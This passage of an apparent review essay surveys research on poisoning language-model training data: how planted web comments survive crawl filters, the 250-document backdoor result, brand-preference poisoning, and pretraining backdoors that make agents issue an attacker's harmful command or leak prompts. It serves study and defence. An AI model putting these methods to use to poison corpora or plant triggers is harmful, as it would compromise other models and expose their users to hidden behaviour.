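*Olmo 3* describes a pool of candidate training data in which Wikipedia supplied only about 0.067% of the documents. But 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents is more than 400,000, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for a backdoor. Timing is a bigger obstacle than Wikipedia's small share. The Olmo team published their model in late 2025 but used a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, so edits made after that month could not reach the model through that copy.

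In response to the attack on image datasets, six of them, including LAION-400M, now publish a cryptographic hash of every image, which no longer matches if the image changes at all. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The LAION maintainers therefore made the hashes optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots. Carlini and colleagues advised them to copy articles in random order, or to delay each snapshot by a day so that moderators had time to revert malicious edits.

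Neither remedy works for the rest of the web, because Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to revert a bad edit before the crawler arrives.

### The odds for a comment

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who leaves comments on other people's websites and has no idea which pages a developer will use. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

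The second and third apply only to pages that passed the earlier steps. To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 for the code of common comment systems, and found it on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the genuine comments in saved copies of the pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, so nothing was posted on real websites. They ran these edited copies through the text extractor and filters from the open pipeline behind Olmo 3. The table shows what happens to 10,000 crawled pages in this process.

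| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, and all five to 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

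An attacker who chooses pages carefully would do better than 0.13%, because that figure counts pages without comments as failed attempts, and anyone can see whether a page has comments. Among pages that do, the inclusion probability is about 4%. The language filter is just as easy to anticipate. If the attacker uses only English pages, the remaining rates multiply to nearly 10%, assuming English pages fare no worse than others at the other steps. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model, shows how much language matters. Its filters kept 0.16% of the 2.3 billion documents in one crawl, before duplicates were removed. Fewer than 1% of the 2.3 billion were in German, but 19% of those survived.

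However, an appendix to Graf and colleagues' paper lists 372,883 pages with comment systems, and only 84,429 of them (23%) accept posts from people without an account. An attacker who never registered could therefore post on only about 0.03% of all crawled pages. Spam filters and human moderators would reduce this share further, and Graf and colleagues could not model defences that leave no trace in a saved page. The appendix also raises doubts about the 3.4%. It lists twice as many pages with comments as the total number of pages examined in the main scan, but from half as many archive files, so the two counts cannot describe the same sample.

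The filters score whole pages, so a comment under a decent article benefits from the article's quality. Graf and colleagues tested a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page carrying it passed. They also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier attempts had survived, but this did not significantly improve the results. That would make sense if a page's score depends mostly on the other few hundred words on it.

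Repeated crawling of the same pages may also help the attacker. The pipeline behind Olmo 3 keeps only the most recent of several near-identical copies, so if someone adds a comment to an old article, the version with the comment could replace the clean one. The clean version could still be the one kept if a moderator deletes the comment before the next crawl. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicates made no difference to their results, but their pages all came from one crawl. The Olmo developers also repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times in training, so the model might train on a comment on a well-written page more than once.

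All these figures depend on one open pipeline, and a small change of settings can block this route entirely. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus drawn from German academic websites, the developers set the extraction software to leave out comments, one of the defences that Graf and colleagues propose.

### Do the filters single out hostile text?

Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that filters remove an attacker's text about as often as anyone else's, a question the first section left open. After extraction, 5.5% of pages with their planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments, a gap they do not consider significant.

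Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested text that people are actually feeding to crawlers. Poison Fountain is a service that gives crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", which traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. It strings words together according to how often they follow one another, so the text reads normally for a few words but makes no sense as a whole. The researchers reproduced three public filtering pipelines and measured how much of each kind of text passed through them.

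| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text seems to have survived filtering at a higher rate than ordinary pages in two of the three pipelines, but only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. If all the ordinary pages that survived were in English, then English pages survived at about 31% under FineWeb and 54% under C4, both higher than Poison Fountain's rates. The filters do not seem to have removed Poison Fountain's text because of its mistakes. Most of the text reads like software documentation, and most of the losses came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate.

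Whether a page passed the filters depended more on its punctuation than on whether its content was true. In a tarpit that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt for testing, FineWeb's filters accepted 91.9% of pages when paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4% when they did not. A pipeline designed for code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code they checked by hand was defective. They also tested three published poisoning attacks and found that the survival rates of poisoned texts and their clean originals differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

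These results, like those of Graf and colleagues, come from reproductions of the pipelines, but one result comes from a real corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues knew that Common Crawl had saved 36 Nepenthes pages across two of its 2025 crawls. Their version of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived. They searched the more than 443 million documents from those crawls in the released FineWeb corpus and found one Nepenthes page. One page is too few to confirm the 3.0% rate, but it shows that deliberately planted nonsense has passed from the web into a released training corpus.

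Filters that discard honest and hostile text at similar rates reduce the number of poisoned documents but hardly change the poison rate. If an attacker wrote 1% of the web's comments about printers, roughly 1% of the comments left after filtering would still be the attacker's. Shilling researchers usually state the size of an attack as a percentage of profiles, and heavy filtering does little to stop an attack that depends on such a percentage. It protects much better against an attack that needs a certain number of documents, because the attacker has to plant many documents for each one that reaches the corpus.

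### Why advertisements fail

Buying adverts looks like an easier way to put text on millions of pages. Most online adverts are programmatic, meaning software auctions the space while the page loads and the site's owner never approves individual adverts. No moderator blocks them, and the sites want the revenue.

Graf and colleagues found that almost no advertising text reaches a crawler. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that auction the slots, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. None of the slots contained a text advert. Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, in case other developers' crawlers run the scripts. Most slots filled up, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding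 page. Another 5.6% contained text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code rather than anything from advertisers.

An attacker can reach a huge number of human readers through automated advertising and still add nothing to the corpus. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and places on the page like any other text, and which would be hard to buy in large numbers.

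### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether poison survives this rewriting, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of it in pages that had passed the filters, with at least 250 pages for each kind. They then prompted GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The rewriting removed nearly all the text that looked unnatural. Only 1.2% of the passages that paired a trigger with a string of random characters survived, and only 1.0% of those that taught a model to repeat its instructions word for word. Harmful answers to harmful questions kept their content in 70.0% of cases, but the nonsense word meant to trigger them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3% of the rewritten pages, as one would expect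 from a faithful paraphrase.

Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but poorly against belief manipulation. The claims that survive rewriting are also the kind of poison most like a push attack. A backdoor trigger made of ordinary words might survive better than the ones Graf and colleagues tried. The defence also requires the developer to discard the original page, since training on both versions still exposes the model to the trigger.

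### How much open web text the strongest models use

The web is still the largest source of training data where developers publish their data. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens in the main training mix of *Olmo 3*. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token corpus made entirely of web pages. General web documents were also the largest component of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026), whose data was collected up to March 2026.

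Developers also reuse one another's corpora. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus came from a collection released by NVIDIA. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined several public corpora and had to remove 11.6% of the tokens as duplicates, mostly because three of the corpora derive from Common Crawl. A poisoned page that gets into one popular corpus may therefore end up in models whose developers never crawled the web. In contrast, a fake profile in a recommender system normally affects only the site where it was created.

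Filters are not necessarily getting stricter, either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that began with 245 billion raw pages, partly from Common Crawl and partly from commercial suppliers. Its developers calculated that the usual rule-based filters would remove 80–88% of the tokens from web pages about science, code and mathematics, and they now filter each subject area separately. This change is sensible because the usual rules handle genuine documentation badly. But rule-based filtering was also the strictest of the three filters in Graf and colleagues' calculation, so relaxing it lets in more planted text along with the good pages.

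Much less is known about the leading commercial models. In its summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says that its own crawler collected data from March 2024 to July 2026 and may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, processed with deduplication and classification. Open web text is clearly still used, but these descriptions do not give its share. Someone who can only post comments could not add text to the licensed and private data.

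Graf and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's own crawler may visit different pages, return more or less often, and use different filters. An outsider therefore cannot assume that the 0.13% holds for Claude or GPT, where the true figure could be higher or lower. European rules now require providers to name their crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, with a shorter list for small companies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These disclosures would help to establish whether a particular website was in the data, but not whether the extraction software kept its comments.

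## What poisoned text does to a trained language model

A poisoned document that reaches the corpus affects the finished assistant only if the model learns from it in pretraining and post-training does not remove what it learned. To test this, researchers must train models from scratch on text they have poisoned, and the cost has limited them to a few experiments on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

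### Four attacks, three survivors

Zhang and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2024. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained the models on only clean data, in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

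Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, using poisoned documents that looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. An outsider can't know how a developer will format such conversations in post-training, so the team used the chat templates of five existing models, none of which matched the template they used in their own post-training.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker's aim | Result after post-training |
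|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Gibberish answers | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Prompt stealing | Yes | The model repeats its prompt, which may be confidential | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Yes | The model complies with harmful requests | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | No | The model favours a product or a false claim | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

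An answer counted as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and at 100 the model gives a typical token a probability of about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, which was their strongest. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and 0.001%, which is a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, still had a clear effect after post-training. The experiment doesn't show how little poison the other attacks need.

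The jailbreak's failure is hard to interpret. Earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training did not remove backdoors inserted by fine-tuning, so Zhang and colleagues' result is good news for developers if it holds. But the trigger still changed the answers, which often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn anything as complicated as a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, a more capable model might learn to give one.

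The belief manipulation attack covered 100 comparisons, half between products and half between facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions in the poison and kept 10 for testing. If the poison was divided equally, each comparison got about a million tokens. They published the size of the shift in probabilities only in charts, but they also printed one answer that a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model generated after post-training. The question was whether Texas is larger than California, and the answer was no, with false areas for both states. The poison can therefore affect the text a model generates, although one chosen example doesn't show how often.

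### The 250-document result

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, larger models should be harder to poison because the attack requires more text. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They trained their 600-million-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens and their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion.

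They trained models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poison was again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise in perplexity of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged.

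With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at all of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

"Near-constant" describes the runs with 500 documents better than those with 250. Charts in a summary by Anthropic, which took part in the research, show that with 500 documents, the four model sizes finished with perplexity rises between about 355 and 460. With 250, the smallest model reached only about 240, while the others were mostly between 400 and 500. The charts also suggest that 100 documents may have been slightly too few for the larger models. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after reading roughly 100 to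 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after roughly 150 to 250. Souly and colleagues tried only three amounts, so 250 is the smallest that worked, and the true minimum may be lower.

Souly and colleagues then tested a subtler backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original pretraining. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, even as the poison rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed into a few training steps. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates to the model.

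The backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and drew no conclusion about why. In another test, they poisoned the model near the end of pretraining and then trained it on clean text for about 1,000 steps. The backdoor weakened quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Pythia's full training took 143,000 steps, so the clean training lasted less than 1% of a normal run and doesn't show what would happen to poison that appeared only in the first months of training.

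Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated it, but this soon became rare. A developer testing for backdoors with approximate guesses at the trigger would therefore be more likely to find one before much clean training had taken place.

Souly and colleagues found that when they poisoned fine-tuning data, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. In one experiment, they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They obtained similar results with a backdoor that made the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests. These experiments support the general finding,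 but someone posting on the web usually has no access to fine-tuning data.

### Does the backdoor reach the assistant?

Souly and colleagues did not post-train their gibberish-producing models, so the 250-document result applies to models that have only been pretrained. They did simulate safety training for the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated the backdoor. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened it considerably without removing it.

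This simulation may make post-training look more effective than it is. The examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, speaking German. Souly and colleagues chose them because real safety training similarly opposes harmful answers. But a developer who doesn't know a backdoor exists has no reason to train against an unusual behaviour such as switching languages or writing gibberish. The experiment is better evidence about planted jailbreaks than about these behaviours, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that ordinary safety training removed the jailbreaks they planted.

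Independent replications of the 250-document result are hard to find, perhaps because repeating it means pretraining dozens of models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the result but warns against generalizing too far from it. The experiment tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models much smaller than the leading ones, so it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues and Anthropic express similar reservations about more complex behaviour.

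Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page entered the corpus could make that page longer. This assumes that a model learns as much from one long page as from many short ones, which the researchers did not test. The language-switching experiments give some reason to doubt it, since poison was less efficient when concentrated in a few training steps.

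### Changing a preference between brands

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues tested something much closer to a push attack. They tried to make models prefer Citroen to Renault, Boeing to Airbus, and Pfizer to Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first brand. They used 40 of these as poison and kept 20 for testing.

They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, then applied supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations. The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the brand names swapped. Before fine-tuning, a clean 1.3-billion-parameter model gave the answer favouring the attacker's brand the higher probability 52.5% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison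 added to this rate, compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% of tokens poisoned | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poisoned | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poisoned | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
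| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the attack clearly worked. At the lowest poison rate, its effect grew with model size, but the larger models were also trained on more text, and so on more poison. After fine-tuning, most of the effect was gone. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. In the two largest models, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to the two or three points that remained, so they may be mostly noise.

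These figures come from poisoned text with speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant". Developers can easily filter out these labels, so Graf and colleagues also tried "Q" and "A", and no labels at all. Before fine-tuning, unlabelled text worked almost as well, adding 18.2 points in the largest model. After fine-tuning, it had no visible effect in the two largest models (changes of +0.1 and −0.3 points), but it had a larger effect than the other formats in the two smallest.

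Unlabelled text most resembles an ordinary web comment, so this result is discouraging for a would-be shiller. But even each unlabelled example was a question followed by an answer. Graf and colleagues did not test ordinary product reviews or articles that praise one brand without mentioning the other.

The doses were also very large. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 tokens per parameter takes 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% poison rate means 52 million tokens of poison. If each of the 40 examples was about 50 tokens long, each appeared roughly 26,000 times in training. Even the 0.001% rate meant about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With similar amounts of poison, their attack made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish on demand, while the 0.001% attack moved a brand preference by 11 points before fine-tuning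 and about 2 points afterwards.

Graf and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the lasting bias that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poison does not explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues probably used far less for each comparison. The bias they found also lasted through an extra post-training step. Two other differences might matter. The groups fine-tuned on different conversations, and half of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons were about facts instead of brands. Until someone varies these conditions in a single experiment, it is unclear how much of a planted preference an assistant would keep.

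### Behaviour that never appears in the training data

Searching a corpus for suspicious behaviour will not always reveal poison. All the attacks described so far put examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, or something close to it, into the corpus. In *Winter Soldier*, however, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data.

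Their method resembles the optimised shilling attacks described earlier. A computer searches for text that would change the model's parameters in much the same direction as training on the secret itself would. The researchers intended this as a tool for dataset owners, who could use the secret to check whether someone had trained a model on their data without permission.

The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. The test was whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's most likely next tokens after the secret prompt. For the largest model, the probability of so many matches occurring by chance was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. The model had therefore almost certainly learned from the poison, but making the response's tokens more likely is a weaker effect than making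 the model write the response every time. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better.

An attacker would also have trouble using the method. The poison was a jumble of words and fragments, and a standard quality filter classified all of it as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and tokenizer. They found that poison made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, but they did not test it with other tokenizers or after post-training.

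### Poisoned agents

Agents are language models that can act on a computer, for example by running commands, so a backdoor in an agent could do more than produce bad text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent issue a harmful command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Post-training on clean data included supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised 200 tasks and was rewarded for solving them.

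The researchers compared two triggers, an ordinary kind of text that might appear in a user's own request and a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. They tested about 1,000 requests for each trigger and let the agent attempt each one 32 times. The table shows the results with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

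| Model size | Trigger | Harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts | Harmful command per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into any machine, but a particular user who makes one request faces the lower risk in the last column. The results also varied widely between training runs. The 51.9% for the middle model is an average of three runs ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

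Even so, this is the strongest evidence that a pretraining backdoor can survive thorough post-training. Poisoned models first issued the harmful command regularly after supervised fine-tuning, which taught them the format of an agent's conversations, and later steps hardly reduced how often they did so. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. Scores on ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning.

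However, the attack needed a lot of poison. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model, using one training run for each rate. With 0.1% poison, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 20.0% of requests. It did so for 0.8% of requests with 0.01% poison, and for 1.4% with 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents. Ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish therefore had only a marginal effect here. Hu and colleagues did not try lower rates with the ordinary trigger, which worked much better at the 0.1% rate.

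The evidence that poisoned behaviour survives post-training comes from Zhang and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues' own experiments. Hu and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues' work as earlier evidence, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, and they nearly eliminated the language-switching one. Nicholas Carlini, Javier Rando and Yiming Zhang each worked on at least two of these three backdoor studies, so the results are not fully independent.

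### Hidden triggers and everyday recommendations

Triggered behaviour seems to last better than a shift of opinion, though not always. In the clearest contrast, the agent backdoor remained strong after three steps of post-training, while Graf and colleagues' brand preferences mostly disappeared after one. But Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak failed despite having a trigger, and their belief manipulation survived without one.

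What a model learns in post-training may matter more than whether the poison has a trigger. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so it works directly against a jailbreak. It probably contains nothing that contradicts a rule about an obscure phrase. A brand preference could fall in between, since an assistant learns to answer questions about many products, often in a balanced way. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of the experiments tested it.

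The effect of model size also differs between attacks. Larger models kept less of the brand preference after fine-tuning but were more likely to carry out the agent attack. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt stealing but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that all poisoning gets easier as models grow.

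Unlike shilling, a backdoor needs a trigger, so it has no effect on most conversations, and the attacker usually has to get the trigger into the prompt. The ordinary-text trigger in the agent experiment is a partial exception because some users would supply it themselves. This makes it similar to a segment attack, which affects only people with particular tastes.

The best evidence about poisoning therefore concerns the attacks that least resemble shilling. Of the experiments described here, only the belief manipulation attacks try to change answers to everyday questions, and both groups measured probabilities. Nobody in these studies asked a poisoned assistant an open question such as "Which car should I buy?" many times and counted its recommendations.

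Post-training makes the comparison even harder, because the simple recommenders have no such stage. Shilling experiments may therefore help us understand how a pretrained model absorbs biased text, but we can't use them to predict how much of that bias an assistant will retain after post-training.

### Larger models and longer training

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers prepared more than 20 times as much text for the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Researchers tested only the gibberish attack at 13 billion parameters, and only before post-training. The most complete post-training used a 4-billion-parameter model and 200 practice tasks, a tiny amount compared with a commercial assistant's post-training.

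Many developers also add a training stage between pretraining and post-training. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens of selected text. If that text is cleaner than the open web, the stage might weaken a backdoor, as continued training did for Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and list its effect as unknown. They expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but results from three model sizes are weak evidence for that, especially since fine-tuning removed more of the brand preference from larger models.

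Developers could settle much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their large training runs at several poison rates, then check which ones still work in the finished assistant. This would add very little to the cost of training they had already planned, and it would test the full pipeline at a scale outside researchers cannot afford.

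## Whether the attacker's share or absolute count decides success

Researchers usually describe a fake-profile attack by its share of profiles, whereas the best-known result on poisoning language models is a count of 250 documents. If success depends on the share, an attacker has to write more text each time developers enlarge their corpora, but if it depends on the count, a larger corpus offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

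The attacker's share also depends on what is counted. Lam and Riedl's bots rated every film on the site, so they made up a small share of the users but a much larger share of the ratings.

| Bots' share of | 25 bots | 100 bots |
|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| All ratings | 7.8% | 25% |
| Ratings of a film with 17 genuine ratings | 60% | 85% |
| Ratings of a film with 105 genuine ratings | 19% | 49% |
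| Ratings of a film with 2,654 genuine ratings | 0.9% | 3.6% |

The last three rows are local shares, the attacker's fraction of the data relevant to one target. With 100 bots, fake ratings outnumbered genuine ones on half of the 22 target films. On the user-based system, the bots helped obscure films far more than popular ones, even though every target received the same number of fake ratings, so the count alone did not decide the outcome. Local share did not fully explain the results either, because popularity made no clear difference on the item-based system.

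Document counts are also an imperfect measure, because documents vary in length. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. Graf and colleagues planted questions and answers of about 50 tokens, so 420,000 tokens would make about 8,400 of their texts.

### A limit on average distortion

One theoretical result puts a limit on what a given share of fake profiles can do, whatever the profiles contain. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved it for recommenders that they call linear. Such a system learns a probability for every possible set of ratings that a user might give. Suppose it would learn the probabilities H from the honest profiles alone and F from the fake ones alone. If fakes make up a fraction r of the profiles, a linear system trained on both learns the weighted average

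M(x) = (1 − r) · H(x) + r · F(x)

for every set of ratings x. Since F(x) cannot be negative, M(x) is at least (1 − r) · H(x). However cleverly the attacker designs the fakes, they can reduce the probability of an honest user's ratings only by the factor 1 − r, and so

H(x) / M(x) ≤ 1 / (1 − r)

Yan and Van Roy measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of this ratio over honest users. If the ratio never exceeds 1/(1 − r), its average logarithm cannot exceed ln(1/(1 − r)). That is the distortion of a user's whole set of ratings, but a recommender predicts ratings one at a time. The divergence for the whole set equals the sum of the expected divergences of the successive predictions, and none of these is negative. The first n predictions therefore cannot use up more than the total, which gives

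average distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

The total distortion an attacker can cause is fixed, so the average distortion per product shrinks as the user rates more products. This happens because each time a user's rating contradicts the fake profiles, the system gives those profiles less weight in predicting that user's next rating.

In Yan and Van Roy's example, manipulators supply 10% of the data and the system predicts only whether a user will like a product. The total distortion is at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, so the average over 21 ratings is at most 0.005. The loss of accuracy cannot exceed the square root of half the average distortion, which here is 0.05. A system that was right 80% of the time would therefore still be right at least about 75% of the time. Yan and Van Roy suggest that a site could ask new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. However, the formula limits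 only the average loss over those 21 predictions, so the loss on the 22nd could be larger.

The r in the theorem is a share of profiles, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of ratings. For Lam and Riedl's 100 bots, r would be 1.3%, their share of profiles, rather than 25%, their share of ratings.

As Yan and Van Roy acknowledge, the limit also gives little information about the one product that a shiller cares about. A hundred average bots raised the predicted ratings of 22 films by 1.3 points in the user-based system. Averaged over all 3,404 films on the site, that is less than 0.01 points per film, so a very small average change does not rule out a successful push.

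### How nearest-neighbour systems escape the limit

Nearest-neighbour systems are not weighted averages of this kind, and Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which their distortion never shrinks. Every honest user likes the odd-numbered products and dislikes the even-numbered ones, but has rated only some of the products. For each honest profile, the attacker creates a fake one, copying the existing ratings and rating the remaining products opposite to the honest users' tastes.

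Suppose the system wants to predict whether a new user will like the next odd-numbered product. It looks for profiles that have rated the product and agree with everything the user has rated so far. Three groups of equal size qualify:

- honest users who rated the product
- the fakes that copied those users
- fakes that filled a gap with the wrong rating.

The first two groups give the right answer, so the system predicts 2/3 instead of 1. It makes the same error at every odd-numbered product, however many ratings the user has given. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear system where half the profiles are also fake, the upper limit on this error falls below 0.24 after seven ratings and reaches 0.09 after 40.

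The fakes succeed because honest users don't rate every product. The fakes are half of the profiles but supply two-thirds of each product's ratings, and a nearest-neighbour system uses only the profiles of people who have rated the product. Its predictions therefore depend on the fakes' share of that product's ratings. The linear system that Yan and Van Roy tested also counts people who have not rated the product, treating a missing rating as equal support for every possible rating. Those honest profiles make its predictions more cautious, so a few fakes cannot so easily control the predictions for an obscure product.

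Yan and Van Roy then tested three systems on Netflix ratings of 500 films, adding enough fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. A linear system and one that becomes linear with enough data both stayed below the limit. The nearest-neighbour system went far above it and was the least accurate of the three for users with long histories. But the fake profiles promoted 250 films at once, so the test does not show how well the first two systems would resist an ordinary attack promoting one product.

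### Why a backdoor is compatible with the limit

A backdoor can let a minute share of the corpus completely control how a model responds to a trigger without breaking this rule. The limit is an average over the histories of honest users, which never contain the trigger.

The weighted average shows how this works. Once the system has seen some history x, the weight it gives to the fakes is

w(x) = r · F(x) / [(1 − r) · H(x) + r · F(x)]

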